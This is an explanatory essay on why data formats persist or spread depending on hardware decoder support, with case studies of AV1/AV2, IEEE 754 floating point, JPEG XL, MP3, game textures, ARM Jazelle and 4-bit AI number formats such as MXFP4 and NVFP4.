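The alliance behind AV1 expected chips that decode the format within a year of its release and consumer devices within two. Supply problems during the pandemic disrupted that schedule, and AV1's backers turned to software in the meantime. Netflix began streaming AV1 to Android phones in 2020, using VideoLAN's software decoder, dav1d. Televisions had to wait for hardware decoders because their general-purpose processors are too weak to decode AV1 in software. Netflix added AV1 streaming for televisions in late 2021, web browsers in 2022 and devices with Apple's newest chips in 2023, according to TechSpot's *AV1 codec now powers 30% of Netflix streaming*.

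The 500-fold energy gap was for encoding, and software is more likely to keep up with decoding. Google has required phones to include software AV1 decoding since Android 14. But after YouTube began using software decoding by default on Android in 2024, users complained of heavy battery drain and dropped frames. A test by V-Nova, which sells a competing technology, also found dropped frames on many older phones. A Streaming Learning Center writer, who works for a maker of video encoding hardware, was unsure whether the complaints reflected a serious problem or just an online outcry.

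Software decoding drains the viewer's battery, while the streaming company gets most of the benefit from using less data. This may help explain which companies have been willing to rely on it. Netflix, Meta and Google, all members of the alliance, have done so for AV1, and Kwai, ByteDance and Tencent, which own patents on VVC, have done so for that format. Most other services send new formats only to devices with hardware support, according to ScientiaMobile's *AV1 Hardware Decode Adoption Hits 8.46% in 2024Q1*. Viewers on poor connections may still benefit overall from software decoding. In AOMedia's *AV1 at Netflix*, a Netflix engineer argued that the lower data use is worth the extra decoding work on cheap phones when the network is slow or data is limited.

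Phones have been slower to gain circuits for encoding AV1 than for decoding it. Google's Pixel 10, from 2025, was the first phone that could record video in AV1. AMD and NETINT sell streaming companies chips that encode AV1 fast enough for live video. But when researchers at Moscow State University tested such hardware, its picture quality was worse than that of the best HEVC encoder, which would reduce AV1's advantage.

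Video calls can switch to a new format more easily than stored video. Both ends encode and decode during the call, so there is no old library to convert and no second copy to store. Mozilla made AV1 the default for calls in Firefox early in 2025, when most publishers had not yet adopted it for stored video.

By December 2025, AV1 accounted for about 30% of viewing on Netflix and was the second most-used format there. AV1 streams used a third less data than H.264 or HEVC and had 45% fewer interruptions. AV1's share had stayed lower for years because many viewers' devices lacked a decoder for it. At one point Netflix had encoded about two-thirds of its catalogue in AV1, but the format's share of viewing hours was only "in the double digits".

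By 19 March 2026, over 90% of YouTube's catalogue, weighted by watch time, was available in AV1, according to Mynavi News' *次期映像コーデック「AV2」がはやくもYouTubeで使えるように？* (2026). Mediasat's *YouTube plans to switch to the AV2 video codec in early 2027* (2026) reported the same figure as AV1's share of viewing. That is hard to believe, because only about a third of Safari sessions on iPhones could decode AV1 at the time. YouTube can have an AV1 copy of a video and still send H.264 or VP9 to many of the people who watch it.

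### Where AV2 stands

The alliance published the specification of AV2, the successor to AV1, in early June 2026. It had already released a version with all the coding methods in place so that chip designers could start early, according to AOMedia's *AV2*. AV2 needs about 30% less data than AV1 for the same quality, but decoding it takes about five times as much work, as estimated by VideoLAN's president, Jean-Baptiste Kempf. VideoLAN is writing a software decoder, dav2d, and AOMedia's *Alliance for Open Media Releases AV2 Codec, Advancing Next-Generation Open Video Coding* (2026) reports steady progress.

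YouTube plans to send AV2 to web browsers as early as the start of 2027. Clubic's *Votre téléviseur est-il déjà dépassé par l'AV2 ?* reported that YouTube had given no date for televisions, and that no television or streaming box on sale in October 2026 advertised an AV2 decoder. Allegro DVT and VeriSilicon already offer decoder designs that chip makers can build into future products. Apple belongs to the alliance, but the Apple TV it announced in October 2026 decodes only AV1 in hardware. Netflix and Amazon's Prime Video were still evaluating AV2.

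A second copy is harder to justify for AV2 than it was for AV1. In the earlier example, AV1 reduced an hour of video from 2.25 gigabytes to about 0.92, so AV2's further 30% reduction saves less than 0.3 gigabytes. If 30% of views came from devices that can decode AV2, a $10 copy would need about 24,000 views to pay for itself, compared with 5,000 for AV1. Each new format has less data left to save, so replacing the previous one becomes harder.

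Televisions will take the longest to adopt AV2 decoders. Assuming every new set has one from the start of 2029, which is a guess, 30% of sets in use would have one by late 2031 and 64% by the start of 2037. The alliance expects AV1 and AV2 to coexist for a significant period.

### H.264 as the common fallback

The visits analysed in *AV1, H265 support in 2026* took place between January and March of that year, and the underlying records are public as upscaler.video's *WebCodecs Codec Support Dataset*. They give the share of sessions in which the browser could decode the common version of each format:

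| Format | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| VP9 | 99.99% |
| H.264 | 99.94% |
| AV1 | 91.5% |
| HEVC | 85.1% |

These figures probably overstate support among viewers in general, because people who use a free online video tool tend to have modern browsers. They also can't show whether decoding happens in hardware or software, as upscaler.video's *WebCodecs Codec Support Testing Methodology* acknowledges. AV1 support is much higher here than in ScientiaMobile's count of phones with decoder circuits, partly for that reason and partly because this sample is two years newer and includes desktop computers.

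VP9's score is the most informative about lock-in. If browsers can play VP9 as widely as H.264, and VP9 needs less data, then a lack of decoders no longer explains why so many websites still rely on H.264. A service with both AV1 and HEVC copies of its videos could also have reached 99.73% of these sessions without H.264, but it would have to pay for the conversion and maintain two formats instead of one. For a small website whose videos are already in H.264, the saving in data is rarely worth the trouble.

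H.264 did not keep its rivals out. HEVC took over 4K television, VP9 reached almost every browser, and AV1 became the second format on Netflix. The missing circuits cost them time, though how much depended on what else the new format offered:

| Format | Specification | Decoders in products | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEVC | January 2013 | 4K HDR televisions in 2015 | Leading format for 4K and HDR in 2024 |
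| AV1 | 2018 | First phone chip in 2019, iPhones in 2023 | About 30% of Netflix viewing in December 2025 |
| VVC | 2020 | Some televisions and PCs in 2024 | Very few streams in early 2025 |
| AV2 | June 2026 | No televisions or streaming boxes by October 2026 | YouTube plans web streams for early 2027 |

AV1 took more than seven years to reach 30% of viewing on Netflix, which helped create the format and was unusually keen to use it. Streaming Media expects a similar wait for H.267, the planned successor to VVC. H.267's designers aim to finish it in 2028, and if past formats are a guide, few people will be watching video in it before 2034.

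## Arithmetic, images, music and game textures

We can't tell from the history of H.264 how much of its persistence came from circuits, because archives and familiar licence terms also favoured it. These causes are easier to separate in other formats. In computer arithmetic, a new format beat the one used in the most popular scientific minicomputers. JPEG and MP3 stayed in use long after ordinary processors could decode them easily. Phone makers stopped including circuits for running Java programs while people were still writing such programs.

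### A standard designed alongside a chip

Computers store a floating-point number as a sign, a string of digits and an exponent that sets the scale. In the 1970s each manufacturer decided how many bits to give each part, how to round, and what to do with results too small to represent. The Berkeley mathematician William Kahan was the main designer of IEEE 754, the standard that replaced these differing systems. In *Lecture Notes on the Status of IEEE Standard 754*, Kahan (1997) counted over a dozen commercially significant arithmetics from that time. Severance, who interviewed Kahan in 1998, explained that some programmers had to multiply every value by 1.0 to make a program reliable.

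In 1976, Intel began planning a floating-point chip, later called the 8087, to work beside a microcomputer's main processor. Until then, microcomputers had done floating-point arithmetic in software. John Palmer led the design and hired Kahan as a consultant. Kahan recalls asking why Intel should not copy the arithmetic of the VAX, a minicomputer from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which he thought was fairly good. But Intel expected to sell the chip in very large numbers and wanted the best arithmetic for a mass market. MacKenzie adds in *Knowing Machines* that Palmer also worried about programs failing to move between different machines that used Intel chips.

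A committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) took up the question in autumn 1977, and Intel agreed not to finalise the 8087's arithmetic while the committee deliberated. Kahan, his student Jerome Coonen and Harold Stone of IBM submitted a proposal based on Intel's specification. Mary Payne of DEC and William Strecker submitted a counterproposal close to the arithmetic the VAX already used.

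Kahan remembers the treatment of very small numbers, called underflow, as the main remaining difference between his proposal and DEC's. Cody, a member of the committee, also puts underflow at the centre of the dispute in *Analysis of Proposals for the Floating-Point Standard* (1981), but he identifies a more basic incompatibility. Kahan's proposal reserved two exponent values for special cases such as infinity, while DEC's reserved only one. Cody thought that without this difference, either side could have built the other's main features into its own scheme.

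Underflow would occur if a program subtracted X = *m* from Y = 1.25*m*, where *m* is the smallest ordinary number in the proposed 32-bit format, about 10⁻³⁸. The answer, 0.25*m*, is too small for the ordinary format, so DEC's scheme would replace it with zero. If the program then added X back, it would get *m* instead of 1.25*m*. A program could also check that X and Y differed before dividing by their difference, and still divide by zero.

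Kahan's proposal filled the gap between zero and *m* with extra, evenly spaced numbers. These have fewer significant digits the closer they are to zero, so engineers call the method gradual underflow. It stores 0.25*m* exactly, and the program gets Y back.

DEC's side replied that the lost digits could do damage later. Multiplying one of the tiny numbers by a large one gives a result of ordinary size that may have very few correct digits. The draft rules flagged some of these cases as errors, but inconsistently. Multiplying 0.75*m* by 5 or 8 triggered an error, but multiplying it by 6 did not. Cody thought each side could produce such examples forever and that the committee should choose whatever worked best in common situations. He favoured gradual underflow.

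Opponents also argued that it would slow down every calculation. A DEC hardware engineer told the committee that nobody could build fast circuits for the proposal. Kahan knew a way to do it but could not describe it, because Intel had let him disclose the number formats but not the chip's internal design. He could, however, show the work of George Taylor, a student designing a replacement arithmetic board for DEC's own VAX. Taylor explained the board to the committee, and Kahan says everyone present could see it was feasible.

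According to Kahan, DEC became discouraged in 1981, when G. W. Stewart, an expert it had hired to examine gradual underflow, concluded that it was on balance the right choice. But MacKenzie reports that the committee had already given Kahan's proposal the necessary two-thirds majority in spring 1980, so Stewart's report may have ended DEC's resistance but can't have decided the vote. MacKenzie gives more weight than Kahan does to who took part. Payne complained that most active members came from the San Francisco Bay Area, which also hosted all but one of the meetings, and that mainframe makers had almost no representation. Kahan thinks IBM, Cray and Control Data could have blocked the proposal. In his view, Cray and Control Data saw no reason to worry about microprocessors, while IBM knew they were coming but attended only as an observer.

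The IEEE approved IEEE 754 in March 1985, by which time the major microprocessor makers had adopted it. DEC's installed base had not protected its format, probably because few microcomputers had any floating-point circuits to replace. An 8087 buyer gave up nothing, whereas a VAX owner who switched formats would have had to worry about old programs. MacKenzie notes that most VAXes, Crays and IBM mainframes still did not claim to comply with the standard when he wrote.

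He uses Arthur's model of increasing returns to explain how the standard later became entrenched. As IEEE 754 spread, programmers wrote more software for it, so makers of new machines adopted it to run that software. Circuits contributed to this cycle but didn't guarantee that people would use all the standard's features. Kahan complained in 1998 that compilers and programming languages still lacked proper support for features that practically all hardware provided. The IEEE has since begun a similar standardization effort for machine-learning formats.

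### Two arithmetics in one mainframe

IBM's mainframes had used a different format since the System/360 of the 1960s. Its exponent counts powers of 16 instead of 2, so 118.625 is about 0.463 × 16² in IBM's format and 1.854 × 2⁶ in IEEE 754. The first base-16 digit can begin with up to three zero bits, which carry no information. *IBM Hexadecimal Floating Point* (Moler, 2024) explains that the 64-bit version therefore has between 53 and 56 useful bits of precision, while 64-bit IEEE 754 always has 53. The loss matters more in the 32-bit version, which can have as few as 21 useful bits out of 24. *Numerical errors*, from a mailing list for historians of computing, describes the rounding problems this caused scientific users.

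IBM added the standard format in 1998 with its G5 processor, because customers wanted to exchange data with other kinds of computer and because Java required IEEE arithmetic, which was slow to imitate in software (Slegel and Averill, 1999). IBM expected the old format to dominate for several more years, so the designers kept a calculating unit that worked only in base 16. When a program used the standard format, the unit converted the numbers to base 16, calculated, and converted the result back with the rounding the standard requires.

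The unit could deliver one result per cycle in the old format and one every two cycles in the new. Supporting both took relatively little extra chip area. IBM supplied users of older mainframes with software that imitated the new instructions, which was good enough for programs that used them lightly.

IBM had no need to make its customers switch, and its *IEEE binary floating-point* advises them not to move existing programs to the standard format without a specific reason. Current mainframes support both formats and a decimal one, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Customers have replaced their machines many times since the 1960s, but every new machine has had to run the old programs. How long the old format must be supported therefore depends on how often customers replace their software, which can be far less often than they replace their hardware.

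Some data also remains in the old format. In 2024 technical support staff at MathWorks, which makes mathematical software, received a request for a tool to read it. Moler, who had assumed the format was gone, found it in preserved files in seismology, space research and government archives. He wrote converters of about twenty lines each that work on any computer, so an archive can keep such a format readable indefinitely without any chip that supports it.

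### JPEG and MP3

JPEG dates from 1992. Cameras often contain circuits that write JPEG files, but a browser can decode one in software in a fraction of a second. Decoding in hardware therefore gains too little efficiency to explain why the format is still so common. Its main advantages are that billions of pictures already use it and practically every program can open them.

Replacing JPEG would also save little money. At the half a cent per gigabyte used in the video example, delivering a 200-kilobyte photo a million times costs a website $1, so a format that cut the file by 60% would save 60 cents. Visitors on slow connections would notice faster loading, which may be worth more, but a site owner who is satisfied with JPEG has little reason to switch.

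JPEG XL, an intended successor to JPEG, avoids many of the usual drawbacks of conversion. A program can repack an existing JPEG as JPEG XL, making it about 20% smaller, and later recover the original file exactly. According to a proposal to add the format to Chrome, reproduced in a WebKit bug report, delivery networks were interested in storing pictures as JPEG XL and converting them back to JPEG for browsers without support. The networks would not have to store second copies, which were the main expense for video publishers.

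Even so, browsers were slow to adopt the format. According to Cloudinary, which helped develop it, Chrome and Firefox added experimental support in 2021 but left it off by default. In October 2022, Chrome's developers announced that they would remove that support. *Google unkills JPEG XL?* reprints their reasons, which included too little industry interest, too little improvement over existing formats, and the burden of maintaining the code. The post dismisses the first reason because Meta, Intel and Adobe were among the format's supporters.

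Mozilla worried about security, because any web page can send a browser an image and the original decoder had 100,000 lines of C++, a language in which memory errors can let attackers in. It promised to ship the format if Google's researchers wrote a compact decoder in Rust, a language that prevents most such errors, and they did. Slashdot's *JPEG-XL Image Support Returns To Latest Chrome/Chromium Code* (2026) reported that Google merged the new decoder into Chrome's code in December 2025 and connected it the following month. The decoder adds about 406 kilobytes to the browser, according to TechRadar. Neowin's *Chrome to support much smaller, faster images* noted that users at first had to switch it on themselves.

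In August 2026, Mozilla's *Intent to Ship* (2026) announced that Firefox would support JPEG XL and that Chrome planned to as well. Safari has had partial support since 2023. Mozilla expected the format to work in all the main browsers by the end of 2026. Adoption required no new chips. The delay came from a handful of browser makers, any of which could make the format unreliable for websites by leaving it out.

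JPEG XL also has a rival in AVIF, an image format based on AV1, which Firefox has supported since 2021. Mozilla compared the two on a photograph and a screenshot:

| Image and quality | AVIF | JPEG XL |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, medium-high | 116 kB | 134 kB |
| Photograph, very high | 227 kB | 264 kB |
| Photograph, lossless | 1.76 MB | 1.45 MB |
| Screenshot, very high | 11.6 kB | 23.8 kB |
| Screenshot, lossless | 164 kB | 92 kB |

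Two images are a small sample, but the results fit Mozilla's general advice to use AVIF for ordinary web pictures and JPEG XL for lossless ones. JPEG XL can also show a rough version of a picture after only a few kilobytes arrive. Neither format is clearly better, which gives a cautious site owner one more reason to keep using JPEG.

MP3 persisted for similar reasons, except that people could not convert their MP3 files without losing sound quality. MP3 discards sounds that listeners are unlikely to hear, and converting a file to another format that does the same discards more. Someone with a large collection would have had to copy every CD again to benefit fully from a better format. That benefit has also shrunk as storage has grown. A thousand four-minute songs at 128 kilobits a second take up less than 4 gigabytes, so halving their size would free little space on a modern phone.

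AAC, MP3's official successor, compresses audio better, and Apple sold songs in it from 2003. The iPod played both formats, so its owners could buy AAC files and keep their MP3s. AAC became common this way without replacing MP3.

Fewer portable players supported Ogg Vorbis, a royalty-free alternative to MP3, and hardware was only part of the reason. Early Archos players used a separate chip to decode MP3, and their main processor was too slow to decode Vorbis. iPods decoded music in software on general-purpose processor cores. Apple never added Vorbis, but volunteers did with Rockbox, a free replacement for the iPod's built-in software. Apple's decision, not the chip, therefore kept Vorbis off most iPods. Spotify later used Vorbis for streaming to its own app, where listeners didn't need to know the format or own files in it.

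### Game textures

A texture is a picture that a game wraps around a three-dimensional object. While drawing, the graphics chip reads small pieces of many textures in an unpredictable order. JPEG and PNG files are poorly suited to this because a program normally has to unpack the whole picture before the chip can use any of it, and the unpacked picture takes up a lot of memory.

The graphics company S3 patented a solution in the late 1990s, S3TC, and Microsoft included it in the graphics software that Windows games use. S3TC divides a picture into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. In its simplest version, each block stores two colours of 16 bits each, and the chip calculates two more colours between them. Each pixel then needs only 2 bits to select one of the four, so a block takes up 64 bits, or 4 bits a pixel. Because every block is the same size, the chip can find the block that contains any given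 pixel and decode only that block. A texture of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels takes up about 2 megabytes with S3TC and almost 17 without compression.

Phones used several different texture formats. iPhones used PVRTC, from the company that designed their graphics circuits, many Android phones used Ericsson's ETC1, and Qualcomm's chips had another format, ATC. ARM later developed ASTC, which spread more widely. S3's patent, which lasted until 2017, probably encouraged this variety. A studio that wanted compressed textures on every device had to make and distribute several versions of each one. Atteneder explains that decoding a PNG on the phone avoided the extra versions but filled the memory, and that compressing the result again into the chip's own format made loading even slower.

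Google and the company Binomial released Basis Universal as open source in May 2019 (Google, 2019). A studio using it distributes one intermediate file, which each device converts to a format its chip can read. The most compact mode, which borrows its block structure from ETC1, works as follows.

1. The studio runs the encoder once. For each block of 4 × 4 pixels, the encoder chooses a base colour and a set of four brightness offsets, and it selects one offset for each pixel.
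2. The encoder looks for blocks with similar colours or patterns and makes them share. It writes the shared values into tables, replaces them in each block with short references, and compresses the references.
3. On the player's device, the game asks the graphics software which texture formats the chip supports and picks one.
4. The converter looks up the references to recover each block's base colour, offsets and selections.
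5. It rewrites these values in the layout of the chosen format, with the help of tables that the developers calculated in advance.
6. The game passes the blocks to the graphics chip, which keeps them compressed in memory and decodes them as it draws.

Suppose a grey block has a base brightness of 100 and offsets of −8, −2, +2 and +8. Its pixels can be 92, 98, 102 or 108. If the chip needs S3TC, the converter can store 92 and 108, and the chip calculates the two values in between as about 97.3 and 102.7, very close to the originals. S3TC stores its colours in fewer bits, which adds a little more error. In the studio, the encoder already compared candidate colours against the picture, so the converter can skip that step and run quickly on a phone.

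The intermediate file is also smaller than the texture it becomes. *GPU Textures as Universal Latents*, from the project's documentation, puts this mode at roughly 0.75 to 2 bits a pixel, so the texture of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels would take between 0.4 and 1 megabyte to download. A second mode gives much better quality in larger files. The first release could produce ETC, PVRTC, and S3TC and its relatives, and ASTC was planned. The list in *basis_universal* now includes ASTC, ATC and, as a last resort for any other chip, uncompressed pixels.

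Dedicated circuits matter more for game textures than for pictures on a web page, because decoding textures in software for every frame would take too much computing time. But the circuits fix only the format used in the chip's memory. If a converter can translate textures into that format with little computation, a studio can publish them in a format that no chip supports. A chip maker can also introduce a new texture format once somebody has added it to the converter.

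### Jazelle and the Java compilers

Programmers distribute Java programs as bytecode, a set of instructions for an imaginary computer. Any device with software to carry out those instructions can run the programs. The simplest such software is an interpreter, which reads, decodes and performs each instruction in turn. Interpreters need little memory but are slow. A just-in-time compiler translates parts of the program into the processor's own instructions shortly before running them. The translated code runs much faster, but it needs memory, and translation may delay the program's start.

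Phones in 2000 had little memory, so running Java on them meant choosing between a fast just-in-time compiler and a slower interpreter that needed less memory. The chip designer ARM offered a circuit called Jazelle to avoid that choice. It translated Java bytecodes into ARM instructions as they entered the processor. Electronic Design's *Java Core Permits Direct Java Byte-Code Execution* reported that Jazelle needed only about 20,000 extra logic gates and could run over 90% of bytecodes directly, with software handling the rest. ARM claimed that it was about as fast as a just-in-time compiler, needed as little memory as an interpreter, and used less power than either.

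Compilers soon became small enough for phones. Shaylor (2002), in *A Just-in-Time Compiler for Memory-Constrained Low-Power Devices*, described one from Sun, the company behind Java, that took up 60 kilobytes and made programs run 5.7 to 10.7 times as fast. The remaining objection was the size of the compiled code. *Use ARM DBX hardware extensions to accelerate Java in space-constrained embedded apps* (2007) still recommended Jazelle on the grounds that compiled code takes four to six times as much space as bytecode.

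ARM itself had already changed course in 2005, when it announced Jazelle RCT, which dropped the direct execution of bytecode and added instructions that helped compilers produce smaller code. An ARM manager said in ADTmag's *ARM RCT Reduces Java Memory Footprint in Mobile Devices* (2005) that developers could now concentrate on optimising their code instead of keeping it very small. Wong reported in *Java Gets New Shot In The ARM* that the translated code could be as little as 10% larger than the bytecode, and that the new instructions also suited other languages, such as Python. ARM later deprecated this version too, according to WikiChip's *Thumb Execution Environment (ThumbEE)*. Phones had less need of either version as memory grew and processors got faster.

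Compilers could replace the Jazelle circuit because programs run the same code many times. Suppose a program runs a loop of ten bytecodes a thousand times. An interpreter has to work out what a bytecode means 10,000 times, and Jazelle does the same work in hardware. A compiler translates the ten bytecodes once and can also remove unnecessary steps. Jazelle did have an advantage over interpreters, but it should have been compared with compilers.

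Jazelle also had few programs that could use it, so it did not gain a following even though millions of phones contained the circuit. According to the open-source project *jzvm*, few devices with the circuit ran software for it, presumably because that software needed a licence from ARM and ARM did not publish full documentation.

Programs entered Jazelle with an instruction called BXJ, which ARM kept for compatibility after removing the circuit. According to a 2009 manual for one of its processors, BXJ acts as an ordinary jump to another part of the program, and Arm's *BXJ* (2026) still defines it that way. If old software uses BXJ correctly, it jumps to an interpreter instead. Keeping the instruction requires almost nothing extra, which may be why it has lasted so much longer than the circuit.

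### When conversion can replace a circuit

The efficiency gap explains little about JPEG and MP3, because software decodes both easily. For textures and Java the gap was large, but the device could convert the data once and use the result many times. If a conversion takes *K* units of work and saves *s* units on each use, it breaks even after *K* ÷ *s* uses. A game drawing 60 frames a second may read the same texture 3,600 times in a minute, so even a laborious conversion is soon worthwhile.

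A viewer usually watches each frame of a video once. Also, a phone that has a decoder circuit for H.264 but not for AV1 would have to decode an AV1 video without a dedicated circuit before it could convert the video to H.264. The publisher can do the conversion instead, but then it has to pay for two copies again. These constraints explain why video depends so heavily on decoder circuits better than the size of the efficiency gap alone does.

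The number of parties involved also had a different effect in each case. IBM could decide alone to support two arithmetics, and a game studio can adopt Basis Universal without asking any chip maker. JPEG XL needed only a few browser makers, yet one refusal was enough to stall it. Ownership did not reliably help either, since ARM controlled Jazelle completely and the secrecy that came with that control probably kept programmers away.

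Circuits had their strongest effect on IEEE 754 when microcomputers were about to get their first floating-point hardware. Intel's chip helped determine which arithmetic the new machines would share. Once programmers had written software for that arithmetic, the software became a reason to keep the format in every later chip, just as old programs kept base 16 in IBM's mainframes.

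## How the number formats of AI chips work

Chip makers have recently added circuits for 4-bit numbers to AI chips, but they disagree about how to encode them, as computer makers did about floating-point arithmetic in the 1970s. The numbers are mostly a model's weights, which are learned in training and reused in inference, and its activations, the intermediate results the model calculates for each input. Using fewer bits per number saves memory and allows smaller, faster multipliers, but leaves fewer values to round to. Formats differ in how they balance the range of values they cover against the gaps between those values.

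### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point number has a sign bit, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent selects a power of two, and the mantissa selects a point between that power and the next one up. Let *s* be the sign bit, *e* and *m* the exponent and mantissa read as whole numbers, and *M* the number of mantissa bits. The value is then

(−1)^s × (1 + m ÷ 2^M) × 2^(e − bias)

The bias is a constant that allows negative powers of two. When *e* is 0, the value is instead (−1)^s × (m ÷ 2^M) × 2^(1 − bias). This formula gives the evenly spaced small numbers of Kahan's gradual underflow.

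Engineers name small formats after their exponent and mantissa bit counts. The four-bit format E2M1 has a sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, and its bias is 1. Its largest value has *e* = 3 and *m* = 1, which gives 1.5 × 4 = 6. The positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and only 0.5 comes from gradual underflow. The gaps widen as the numbers grow, so the rounding error stays roughly in proportion to the number.

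### From 32 bits to 4

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| INT8 | none | none | 127 | 1 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

FP32 is the 32-bit format of IEEE 754. FP16 and BF16 are half its size. BF16 has the same eight exponent bits as FP32 but 16 fewer mantissa bits, so it covers the same range in much coarser steps. FP16 has more mantissa bits than BF16 but a smaller range. It stores 1,001 exactly, while BF16 rounds it to 1,000. The number 100,000 is too large for FP16, but BF16 stores it as 99,840.

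FP8 has two versions. E5M2 covers nearly the same range as FP16 but has only four steps between one power of two and the next. E4M3 has eight steps and a much smaller range.

INT8 has no exponent and represents whole numbers, usually from −127 to 127, so it is more accurate than E4M3 for large values and less accurate for small ones. INT8 rounds 100.4 to 100, while E4M3 rounds it to 104. But INT8 rounds 0.4 to 0, while E4M3 rounds it to about 0.41.

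A 4-bit format has only sixteen codes. E2M1 uses two of them for positive and negative zero, which leaves fifteen different values. INT4 typically covers the whole numbers from −7 to 7, also fifteen values. Software has to scale the data to fit either format before the format is much use.

### Block scaling

To quantize a group of numbers, software divides them by a scale factor, rounds each result to the nearest value in the format, and stores the scale with the results. Multiplying by the scale later approximately recovers the original numbers. If a whole tensor (an array of numbers, such as the weights of one layer) shares a single scale, one large number can make the others much less precise. Suppose the largest number is 60 and most of the others are below 2. In E2M1, the scale has to be 10 to fit the 60, so every number below 2.5 rounds to zero. Language models often contain such outliers,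 especially in their activations.

Block scaling gives each small group of numbers, called a block, its own scale. An outlier then affects only the other numbers in its block. The two best-known 4-bit block formats both store E2M1 values, but they scale them differently:

- MXFP4 is part of an open industry specification called MX. Each block of 32 values shares an 8-bit scale, which has to be a power of two. The format uses 4 + 8 ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits per value.
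- NVFP4 is Nvidia's own format. Each block of 16 values shares an 8-bit scale in E4M3, which includes values such as 1.125. The format uses 4 + 8 ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits per value, and one further scale for the whole tensor adds almost nothing.

The MX specification also has 6-bit and 8-bit versions, MXFP6 and MXFP8, with the same kind of scale. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes in BF16, about 72 in MXFP8, 39 in NVFP4 and 37 in MXFP4.

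NVFP4 needs the tensor scale because E4M3 has a limited range. The largest block scale is 448 and the largest E2M1 value is 6, so a block can't represent anything above 2,688. Software therefore rescales the tensor first, so that its largest number becomes 2,688. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Mistral-7B, a small language model, with and without this step. The model averaged 73.5% on eight tests in BF16. In NVFP4, it averaged 72.1% with the tensor scale and 32.7% without it, which is close to guessing.

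When a chip multiplies two blocks, it multiplies their 4-bit values in pairs, adds up the products, multiplies the sum by both block scales and adds the result to a running total in a wider format. If the scales are powers of two, the chip only has to add their exponents. NVFP4's scales require actual multiplication, which needs more circuitry.

### One block in both formats

Take a block that contains 7.0, 2.6, −1.2 and 0.4, with zeros in all the other places, and set NVFP4's tensor scale to 1.

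*MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard rule for choosing an MXFP4 scale. Software takes the largest power of two that does not exceed the block's largest number and divides it by the largest power of two in E2M1, which is 4. Here the largest number is 7.0, so the scale is 4 ÷ 4 = 1. E2M1's maximum is 6, so the 7.0 becomes 6, and the other numbers round to 3, −1 and 0.5.

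For NVFP4, software usually divides the largest number by 6 and rounds the result to the nearest E4M3 value, according to Gupta, Prairie and colleagues (2026), in *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* Here 7 ÷ 6 is about 1.167, and the nearest E4M3 value is 1.125. Dividing the four numbers by 1.125 gives about 6.22, 2.31, −1.07 and 0.36, which round to 6, 2, −1 and 0.5. Multiplying by 1.125 again gives the stored values:

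| Original | MXFP4, scale 1 | NVFP4, scale 1.125 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 6 | 6.75 |
| 2.6 | 3 | 2.25 |
| −1.2 | −1 | −1.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| Sum of squared errors | 1.21 | about 0.22 |

Most of MXFP4's error comes from cutting 7.0 down to 6. This single block shows how the error arises, but not which format is more accurate in general. If the largest number were 6.0 instead of 7.0, both scales would be 1 and both formats would store the same values. For a block of 6.5, 3, 2 and 1, MXFP4 has a slightly lower squared error, 0.25 against 0.28.

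Software can also choose a different scale to reduce the error. E4M3 includes the powers of two from 1/512 to 256, so software that tries every scale can represent the same 16 numbers at least as accurately in NVFP4 as in MXFP4, unless they need a scale outside that range. In the last example, a scale of 1.625 would reduce NVFP4's error to 0.24. Gupta and colleagues search the scales near the usual one and report a 27% reduction in NVFP4's quantization error.

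### What the finer scales are worth

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares training a model with 8 billion weights in BF16, NVFP4 and MXFP4, each on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 1.36 trillion tokens, or 36% more, to match NVFP4's loss.

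This result comes from NVFP4's own designer and from one size of model. Nvidia also used a training method that it had developed for NVFP4, changing little for MXFP4 except one setting to suit the larger blocks. The method has several parts:

1. About 15% of the layers that do the large multiplications stay in BF16.
2. For some multiplications, software first applies a Hadamard rotation, which spreads outliers over their neighbours. A block of 8, 0, 0 and 0, for instance, becomes 4, 4, 4 and 4. Rotating the other side of the multiplication to match leaves the product unchanged.
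3. Each 16 × 16 square of weights shares a scale, so that the weights have the same rounded values when the model makes predictions and when it learns from its errors.
4. The chip rounds the corrections to the weights up or down at random, with odds that depend on distance. It would round 2.6 to 3 six times in ten and to 2 four times in ten, which is right on average.

Nvidia also used this method to train a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the model scored 62.58% in NVFP4 and 62.62% in FP8. On coding tests, it averaged 56.7% in NVFP4 and 59.5% in FP8, a difference Nvidia suspected was noise. Nvidia did not train an MXFP4 version at this size.

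A paper from Meta, *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026), looks at inference instead. It starts from an accuracy gap of about 10% between the two formats and separates the effect of smaller blocks from that of finer scales. Meta measured accuracy in decibels, which compare the size of the numbers with the size of the rounding error. A gain of 3 decibels halves the squared error. It then estimated the chip area that each change would need, using component sizes from a production design:

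| Change | Accuracy gain | Extra area in the matrix unit |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 16 instead of 32 | about 1 decibel | 2% |
| E4M3 scales instead of powers of two | 3–4 decibels | 12.6% |

Smaller blocks help because fewer small numbers share a scale with a large one. In Meta's tests, the share of activations that rounded to zero fell from 20% to 13%. The finer scales bring most of the gain but also most of the overhead.

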